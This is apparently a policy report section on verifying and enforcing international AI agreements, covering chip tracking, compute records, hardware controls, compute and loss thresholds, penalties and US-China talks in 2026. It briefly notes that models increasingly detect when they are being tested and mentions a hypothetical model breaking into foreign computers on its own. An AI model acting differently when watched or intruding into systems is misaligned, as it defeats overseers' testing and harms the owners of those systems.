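The most detailed scheme comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Owners and users of large AI data centres would confidentially declare what chips they had and what they used them for. Inspectors would then check that

- the declared work really took place as described
- that work, and the models it produced, met the rules
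- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work
- nobody had a large undeclared data centre

A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so three strong checks are of little use if the fourth fails. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its inspectors checked declared nuclear material in the 1980s while the government hid a weapons programme.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. If two independent layers each caught 40 percent of breaches, together they would catch 64 percent.

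*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Researchers from both countries wrote the paper together, which is some evidence that experts on each side can agree on what to study. The researchers warn that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

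| Method | What it can show | How intrusive it is | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Who has the chips and roughly where they are | Low | Feasible for new chips; records of older ones have gaps |
| Inspections | How many chips a site has, and whether they are switched off | Moderate to high | Usable now if the host agrees |
| Records of computation | What the operator says its chips did | Low for totals, high for code and data | Usable now, but weak against a determined cheat |
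| Sample reruns and power sensors | Whether those records are true | High without secure equipment | Needs development |
| Devices between chips | What data the chips exchanged | High without secure equipment | Needs development |
| Features inside chips | What software a chip ran | High, though largely automatic | Basic versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and orders to cheat | Moderate | Usable now, with unknown reliability |

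### Finding the chips

A registry would record each advanced chip when it left the factory and each time it changed hands. An inspector could then visit a data centre and compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry. Registering new chips is practical because few companies make them or their key parts. For example, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

Between visits, a trusted computer nearby could check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. Signals in a cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is still in the right region, but not what it is doing.

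Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that companies own 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could match 15.7 million to a particular owner. They think researchers could trace many of the rest with further work, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

If an Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ would need about 3,200. The million missing chips probably belong to many different owners, but a small fraction of them would be enough for either run.

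Satellites can find most sites with more than about 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, because sites that large need distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000 figure on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Unlike illegal CFC-11, an illegal training run leaves no trace in the air for distant stations to measure.

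They expect that as dangerous models come to need less compute, the search for hidden sites will fail before other checks do. Tracking new chips would help, because members would then need to search for hidden chips mainly when a state joined, and those chips would gradually become outdated.

### Finding out what the chips do

An inspector who walks through a data centre can count chips but can't see whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Switching the site off prevents any training there, and inspectors can easily confirm that it stays off. If the site keeps running, the regime needs records of what the chips are used for.

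Dean and Larsen (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, with the time used and the purpose, and let auditors check the log. In one of their examples, the share of compute used to make models more capable falls from 66 to 20 percent. They concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could still hide the work of 6,000, almost twice the number needed for the 10²⁵ run above.

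Auditors can test a training record by rerunning parts of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, and the auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the calculation and compares the results. If 5 percent of the intervals are false, a random sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one. If only 0.5 percent are false, the chance drops to 22 percent. Small rounding differences between computers can make an accurate record look false, so the developer and auditor would have to agree on how their machines do the arithmetic.

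Power sensors help detect work that is missing from the record altogether. If declared jobs account for only 80 percent of the electricity a data centre's chips used, the operator has to explain the rest. But estimates of a job's power use are imprecise, so a small undeclared job could fall within the margin of error.

### Hardware that reports or limits use

Chips could also keep the records themselves. Many already have secure boot, a feature that lets them start only with approved software. That software could log each job and sign the log with a key that the owner can't read or change.

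Other features would limit what a chip can do. Under one proposal, a chip would run for a set time and then stop until the authority issued a new licence. This would enforce the rule as well as detect breaches, but whoever controlled the licences could also shut down a country's hospitals or banks. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Distrust of the manufacturer may be the largest obstacle. China has reason to suspect hidden functions in American chips, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's. Each would also expect the other's experts to look for ways around the security features. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, so attaching external devices to existing chips may be more practical, especially if both sides can take apart and examine samples of the devices.

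### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might report it. If 200 people know about a breach and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If only 20 people know, it is about 10 percent. A government could also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so whistleblowing is likely to work better against companies than against a state's own secret programme.

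Interviews could reveal inconsistent accounts, and intelligence agencies could look for hidden sites without the host's permission. But an agency may be unwilling to show other members its evidence, because that could expose its sources.

### Testing models and safety practices

Some rules concern what a model can do rather than how it was trained. Outside testers can already examine a model that a developer gives them, but they can't be sure that it is the developer's best model or that their tests will reveal everything it can do. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

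Checking whether a developer follows its own safety rules requires people inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. Getting a government laboratory to admit foreign evaluators on the same terms would be much harder.

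### Protecting secrets

A thorough inspection could expose a developer's most valuable secrets, which are its model's parameters and training methods. One way to protect them is to run the inspector's test on a secure computer that both sides have examined. The developer loads the model and the inspector loads the test, but neither can see what the other loaded, and only the result comes out. A pass or fail reveals very little, whereas copying a frontier model would mean taking out terabytes of data.

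The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. All three had reason to cooperate, so the trial can't show that the method would withstand an attack by a hostile state.

Declaring where data centres are might help an enemy target them, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. States may find it harder to share records of how people use a model, because these records can include medical data or classified work. Operators could keep them for only a few days, or keep only a random sample.

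### From a suspicious signal to a finding of breach

Most signals will be ambiguous, and many will be false alarms. Suppose that two of 200 data centres are cheating, and that a test catches 90 percent of cheats but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sites. It will flag about 12 sites on average, and only about 15 percent of those will be cheating. If the regime then runs a second, independent and equally accurate test on the flagged sites, about 77 percent of those it flags too will be cheating. A single alarm therefore justifies a closer look but not a penalty.

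Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses. The regime would start by asking the state for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts like those some arms control treaties created. If the answer was unsatisfactory, inspectors would examine the site or company more closely, and might see information that the regime normally kept confidential. In an emergency, the regime could ask the operator to switch off the chips while the investigation continued.

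A halt would prevent further harm at that site, but it would be expensive if the suspicion was wrong. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 30,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $20 million. Members might accept halts more readily if the regime compensated operators it had wrongly suspected.

A state could also stall until a training run had finished. If questions, a closer inspection and a decision each took a month, a 90-day run would be over before anyone could stop it. The treaty would need short deadlines. It could also treat refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself, so that a state could not protect a secret project by keeping them out.

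The last step is a formal finding of breach, which should include whether a company acted alone or had its government's support. A government that promptly reports an illegal project on its territory probably did not order it. The accused state should not be able to block the finding, as governments that lose WTO cases now can.

### What should the rule measure?

Good inspections are of little use if the rule measures the wrong thing. Many proposals set a threshold for training compute because inspectors can estimate it from the chips used and the training time. A threshold also exempts small developers. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve.

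The problem became more pressing on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI capabilities. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

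Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size. Two would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations. Neither would have banned the Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but both would require a licence for runs above 10²⁵. The other two would ban runs above 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ operations respectively.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, because unmonitored data centres might already be large enough to be dangerous. A reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so its most capable ones may have used more compute. Other developers may also need more compute than Anthropic to reach the same capability.

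Lowering the compute threshold would cover more of the dangerous models but would be harder to enforce against hidden projects. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. That lower threshold is easy to apply to a company that reports its training runs honestly, but a secret run just above it would need only a few thousand H100s, too few for satellites to find reliably.

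### A limit based on text prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different yardstick in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text they have not seen before. The measure is called log-perplexity, or loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

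Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on this and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expected further transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Loss has an advantage over compute because it also reflects better training methods. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss scores for 13 models on a sample of its own code. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

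Kaplan welcomed the publication of these figures and released Anthropic's own, but he objected to using loss as a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers can easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores on its results.

OpenAI's models support the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) pointed out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

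*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) described how a developer could game the limit with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be very capable, but its score on ordinary text would be infinitely bad, so it would never reach the limit. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worried that developers would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it. They still supported the proposal as part of a wider set of limits, provided a third party judged compliance.

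Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the text into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their scores, measured as loss per token, are 0.8 and 0.625, so the second looks much better. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily produce a shared test text.

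The more basic difficulty for a treaty is that inspectors can measure loss only for models they know about, so a limit on loss would still depend on finding the chips. A regime could use compute to decide which projects to examine, and then use loss, capability tests and safety evidence to decide what their developers may do.

### What states could check now

States could already check whether a developer had published a safety policy, hired outside evaluators and given them a model before release. With the host's consent, inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre or confirm that it was switched off. States could also use satellites and public records to find most very large sites that nobody had tried to hide.

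States cannot yet verify that a rival has not secretly trained a model using around 10²⁵ operations, or that a declared data centre has done only the work in its records. They also have no reliable way to check what a government does with a model it keeps to itself, or what people do with an open-weight model after downloading it. A ban on research into better training methods would be even harder to verify, because much of that research needs few chips.

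Trials could show which of these gaps is likely to close. In one, a government could set up sites of several sizes without telling the search team where they were, and record how many the team found and how long it took. In another, an operator could try to run undeclared work at a real data centre without being detected by the sensors or checks of its records, while a separate team tried to steal secrets through the inspection equipment. The United States and China could run the second trial together on an old model that neither needed to protect. The results should include false alarms and time to detection as well as the share of breaches caught, because a method that catches 90 percent of secret runs only after they have finished would fail Nitze's test.

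## Which penalties exist for AI, and would they be used against a great power?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most complete plan for responding to a breach that inspectors have confirmed. Its International AI Organization would certify states, and members would refuse AI products from any state without a certificate. No such organisation exists, but aviation and shipping regulators already use similar methods.

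### Certifying states instead of companies

National regulators would license and inspect developers, and the organisation would check that the regulators did this properly. Trager and colleagues preferred this to sending international inspectors into laboratories, because a state could keep its developers' secrets within the country and act quickly when a developer broke the rules. A state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its developers.

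If a state lost its certificate, members would bar imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI, and they could stop selling it specialised chips and other inputs. Each member would impose these penalties through its own laws. The plan could start with a small group of states and add others later.

Trager and colleagues' plan covers only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. They expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies, and thought civilian rules could be a trial for military ones. But the plan would not address the breach that rivals fear most, a secret government project.

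### Why members would enforce the ban

A state usually loses something by penalising another, so each member would prefer that the others do it. In the ten-state example, suppose nine states are members and each loses 0.3 by penalising the one outsider. If every member leaves it to the others, no one penalises the outsider.

Trager and colleagues suggested making certification conditional on enforcing the trade ban, after some lead time. A member that kept trading with the outsider would save 0.3 but lose its own certificate. The other eight members would each impose a loss of 0.4 on it, or 3.2 in total, so no member would gain by being the only one to keep trading. States that wanted to avoid enforcing the ban would have to coordinate, a problem that normally falls on states that want to enforce one.

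The ban's survival would depend on how many of the nine states stopped enforcing it together. If four stopped, the remaining five would face five uncertified states. Each enforcer would lose 1.5 by penalising them all and 1.6 by giving up as well, so it would keep enforcing. If five stopped, each of the remaining four would lose 1.8 by enforcing and only 1.2 by giving up, so the ban would collapse.

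These figures treat all states as equal, but the American market is so large that if the United States stopped enforcing, smaller members might follow it rather than cut it off. So although the rule deals well with free-riding by ordinary members, it is weak against defection by the largest.

### Aircraft and ships

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation regulators and publishes its most serious concerns. Other governments then decide whether to admit airlines from the countries it has flagged. After ICAO publicly flagged Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

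Port authorities have even more control, because they can inspect the ship itself, and MARPOL forbids members to treat ships from non-member states more favourably than their own. European port authorities have coordinated their inspections since 1982 and can ban ships that repeatedly fail them, without the agreement of the state where the ship is registered.

Both systems depend on the aircraft or ship physically arriving somewhere. States that enforce the rules also protect themselves, since an unsafe aircraft may crash in the state that admits it. Similarly, a state that bars an unsafe AI service protects its own users. But a ban doesn't protect the state from a dangerous training run abroad, which could harm it whether or not it buys the resulting model.

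### Would trade law allow the ban?

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members from banning imports or favouring one member's goods over another's. They allow exceptions, including for measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided the measures don't discriminate arbitrarily.

A dispute over shrimp is the closest precedent. The United States barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the law's purpose but ruled against how the United States had applied it. The United States had negotiated a treaty with some countries but not with the complainants, had required foreign programmes to be essentially the same as its own, and had refused shrimp from boats that used turtle-safe nets if the boats came from an uncertified country. It then accepted comparably effective programmes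 and made serious efforts to negotiate, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

An AI ban would have a better chance in court if members first invited every state to join and accepted different rules that achieved the same level of safety. The objection about turtle-safe boats is harder to answer. A careful developer in an uncertified state could argue that its model was as safe as any member's. Letting such developers sell would make the ban easier to defend, but it would weaken the pressure on their governments.

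Members could instead rely on the exception for national security, as the United States did when China complained to the WTO in 2022 about American chip controls. Neither argument is likely to get a final ruling, because the WTO has no working Appellate Body. A good legal case might still help members persuade other governments that the ban isn't ordinary protectionism.

### Finding the AI in a product

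A ban on any product whose supply chain includes uncertified AI would cover almost every product. Suppose a car has 200 suppliers, and each has a 2 percent chance of using an uncertified model to write software, design a part or answer customers. The chance that at least one does is 98 percent, and inspecting the car would not reveal it.

A 2021 American law tries to solve a similar problem by presuming that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Laboratories can sometimes tell where cotton grew, which helps to catch false claims. They have no comparable test for AI, although a log of a company's computer use might help. The use of open-weight models is even harder to trace, because a supplier can download one and run it on its own machines without leaving a record with the developer.

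A narrower ban would be more practical. Members could bar the developer's online services and products that contain its models, but allow anything merely made with the models' help. They could also restrict sales of chips, which customs officers can inspect. The uncertified state would keep much of its export trade, so the penalty would be smaller than the original plan implies.

### The other penalties

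The table compares the import ban with the main alternatives. The times are rough and start from a finding of breach.

| Penalty | Who decides | Speed | Cost to those who impose it | Likely reply from the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban | Certifying body, then each member | Months | Higher prices and lost products | Tariffs, and pressure on smaller members |
| Public listing | International body | Weeks | Very little | Reject the finding |
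| EU fine or exclusion | European Commission, subject to the courts | Months to years | Europeans may lose a useful model | Tariffs or personal sanctions |
| Denial of cloud or model services | Companies or their governments | Hours to days | Lost sales and trust | Use domestic suppliers |
| Sanctions on companies | A national government | Days to weeks | Lost sales and disrupted supplies | Order companies not to comply, or withhold materials |
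| Suspension of others' restraint | Each rival | Days | Greater danger for everyone | Speed up its own work |
| Forfeited deposit | An agreed arbitrator | Days | None, and the recipients gain | Refuse to pay another, or leave |
| Force | One or more governments | Hours to weeks | Possibly war | Retaliation |

Publicly listing non-compliant states works mainly when banks or other companies respond to the listing, as they do in finance. It would have little effect on a state with its own chips, cloud services and models.

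### The EU's market

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Using AI for a forbidden purpose can cost a company up to 7 percent of its turnover. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU.

If a developer had revenue of €50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, the largest EU fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be €1.5 billion. Exclusion from the EU market could cost it up to €10 billion in sales each year. Exclusion is therefore the stronger threat, though it also deprives European users of the developer's products. Companies can also put pressure on the EU by withholding products themselves. In 2024 Meta released its text-only open-weight models in the EU but held back those that could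 also interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation.

A foreign government may also retaliate on its companies' behalf. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. That December, the US government barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton from the country over Europe's rules for online platforms. Neither dispute concerned the AI Act, but a large fine on an American AI developer would probably provoke a similar response.

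The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes. It also gives the EU little power over a developer that sells nothing there.

### Cutting off services and companies

Companies can deny cloud services faster than any government can complete a trade case. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Cutoffs like this may lead customers to look for a local supplier.

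Sanctions on a single company can be just as damaging. In April 2018 the United States barred its companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. It then agreed to pay $1 billion, replace its board and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. Trump said his willingness to help ZTE reflected a wider trade deal and his relationship with Xi Jinping.

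The penalty worked because ZTE could not replace American parts. Huawei, which the United States restricted the following year, survived and now makes AI chips. China has also become more willing to resist sanctions on its companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that when the US Treasury sanctioned several Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, Beijing ordered companies not to comply with the sanctions.

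### Suspending restraint

Rivals can answer a breach by no longer complying themselves. In the earlier example of two leading countries, each country's testing benefits both by 1 unit, and a country that tests while its rival doesn't loses 3 units through delay and lost position. If one cheats, the other's payoff falls to −2. The other can get back to zero by suspending its own tests, so its threat to do so is believable.

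The same threat would fail if each country's testing benefited both countries by more than 3 units, because the victim would do better to keep testing. But neither country would gain by cheating at that level, so in this example suspension is a believable threat exactly when it is needed.

The result holds only if both countries judge the danger correctly. If they underestimate it, each may think it is punishing the other when it is making a disaster more likely for both. A regime could limit the damage by suspending its restrictions in stages, for example by allowing somewhat larger training runs before dropping tests altogether.

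Suspension is also a poor response to small breaches. Few governments would abandon a safety agreement over a late report, so the regime would need milder penalties for minor violations.

### Forfeited deposits

States could each pay a deposit when they join and lose it if an arbitrator finds them in breach. Members who enforce this penalty gain money instead of losing trade, which removes the main weakness of other penalties. In the ten-state example, where a state gains 2 units by cheating and the regime catches half of all cheats, a deposit above 4 units would be enough to deter cheating.

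For a great power, the deposit might have to be enormous. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and Russia kept fighting. The freeze differs from the loss of a deposit because Russia still owns the reserves and had not agreed to the penalty in advance, but it still suggests that a state will risk a very large sum for something it considers vital.

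Members may also be reluctant to collect fines. Eurozone rules allow fines for governments with excessive deficits, but finance ministers halted the procedure against France and Germany in 2003. In 2016 they set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. Allied governments did not fine each other over budgets in these cases, so members of an AI regime would probably find it harder to collect from the United States or China.

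A deposit might work better for smaller promises. A country could automatically lose part of it for each week a required report was late, with no vote needed.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes the strongest penalties. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it at a monitored site. Under the earlier assumptions about training speed, about 320 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, while 16 would need about five years.

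The United States and China would lead an executive council, which could later add other states. The draft predicts that most states would follow these two, encouraged by security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Export controls would keep AI chips and the means to make them away from states that stayed out. If those states still tried to build superintelligence, the members would move from diplomatic pressure to economic sanctions and visa bans. If that also failed, they would disrupt the project, by means ranging from sabotaging its computers to bombing them.

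The argument for going this far is that a partial halt would not last. The draft estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The draft also accepts that the plan does not yet have political support, and that it would sacrifice the American lead and some of AI's benefits and create a risk of authoritarian abuse.

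The last step is hard to defend, partly because a run of 10²⁴ operations needs so few chips that governments would often have to act on uncertain evidence. In the earlier example of 200 data centres, 23 percent of the sites that failed two independent tests had not broken the rules. That much doubt would make an attack reckless, though it may not rule out a temporary halt.

An attack could also end inspections. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and outsiders knew less about its enriched uranium than before. A secret AI project would be easier to move than an enrichment plant, because its most important asset is a file containing the model's weights.

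Supporters can reply that milder penalties work better when everyone knows harsher ones may follow. They also think uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, and if they are right, even a substantial risk of a limited war might be worth taking. But this reasoning applies mainly to smaller states. The council could not order an attack on the United States or China without that country's consent, and either could answer with nuclear weapons. The treaty's strongest penalties are therefore for third countries, and its two leaders would have to find other ways to make each other comply.

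### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun with a much smaller step. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) matched this account but called the technology AI instead of the Trump administration's preferred name, "super intelligence".

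The announcement did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

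US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the November meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. He said it would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

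Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control and an intention to write an action plan for the wider relationship, but does not mention an agreement on military AI.

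BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase is missing from the Chinese account too, so it is weak evidence of a new commitment. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

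If Bessent's description is right, the understanding goes further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It probably constrains neither government much for now, since few commanders want to hand a major operation to a machine. It also has no published penalty or means of verification.

These steps could still help. If a developer's model broke into foreign computers without its government's knowledge, a quick explanation could stop the victim from treating the break-in as an attack. But a channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence ministers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit also produced a promise to speed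 up work on military crisis communications.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule that it said would stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls by renting American chips abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to BIS (2026). It took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met.

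Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with headquarters in the United States.
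- Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The limit for significant computing power is 12 million units on the US government's scale, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. At the training speed assumed earlier, these chips could complete a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, which is not much above the draft superintelligence treaty's limit. The US government is evidently willing to enforce a fairly low compute limit abroad without asking other governments to agree.

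The rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in places like Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). But Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule does not cover systems used by online retailers and social media companies, and some of China's largest AI developers belong to such companies. How much these developers lose will depend on how officials interpret the exemption.

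As a model for an AI regime, the rule shows that chip controls can be fast and reach into third countries. But it sets no safety requirements, so a Chinese developer can't regain access by testing its models more carefully. The rule therefore does not show that chip controls can make China follow such requirements.

Using chip controls for competition also reduces their value as a penalty. Suppose unrestricted access to American chips would be worth 5 units to China, and existing controls deny it 4. The United States can then threaten to take away only 1 more. It could offer to restore the other 4 in exchange for verifiable restraint, but this would strengthen its main rival.

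Even the remaining threat may be small. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, and Chinese companies had ordered few of them while the country built its own supply (AsiaOne). He also thought China was probably many years behind. A government that is behind may still buy few of a rival's chips, accepting slower progress now to avoid depending on that rival later.

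### How China could retaliate

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them in response to American tariffs. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. The United States responded to the shortage partly by restricting software that Chinese companies use to design chips, but lifted that restriction in July after China agreed to approve more exports.

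In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China announced much wider controls on rare earths in October, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month, the two governments agreed to suspend their new measures for a year. These episodes are strong evidence that China can make the United States withdraw a technology restriction.

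The United States and China still had no specific agreement on rare earths after their May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to fnnews (2026). The White House said only that China would address American concerns about shortages of minerals such as yttrium and neodymium. Ng reported that the wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new chip rule and an unfinished tariff deal could test the truce.

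China has reasons not to retaliate at once. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* argued that Beijing wanted to extend the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls while it dealt with economic problems at home. The rare earth threat works well now, but it loses value with each use because it encourages other countries to open mines and magnet factories. American chip controls have the same limit, since they have encouraged China to make its own chips.

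An American penalty against China for breaking AI rules would probably start a negotiation about trade in general. The United States might then drop the penalty in exchange for magnets or soybean sales, even if the AI breach continued. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to keep AI safety measures out of trade talks, but both countries would find that promise hard to keep during a shortage.

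### Could anyone penalise the United States?

American AI companies depend on ASML's machines, TSMC's chips and memory from two South Korean companies. In principle, the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could together slow American AI development more than any fine would.

The governments that could withhold chips or chipmaking machines from the United States are unlikely to do so. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and ASML's machines contain American technology. The shipping vote of October 2025 suggests that threats from Washington can change the position of at least some governments. Withholding chips over an AI safety breach would provoke far stronger threats.

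Aviation offers a more encouraging example. The Boeing 737 MAX was a leading American export when one crashed in March 2019, the second to do so within five months. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash and the EU followed a day later, while the American regulator still considered it safe to fly. The United States grounded it on 13 March, and did not punish China or the EU for acting first.

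These bans were easier to impose than a penalty on a state because the crashes were public, the bans covered one product, and each government was protecting its own passengers. Boeing could also end the bans by fixing the aircraft. States might similarly refuse one AI model after an accident while continuing to buy others from the same country. That would be a much smaller penalty than the loss of certification that Trager and colleagues proposed, but states would be more likely to use it. It would come too late if the first serious accident were catastrophic.

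### What might bind both

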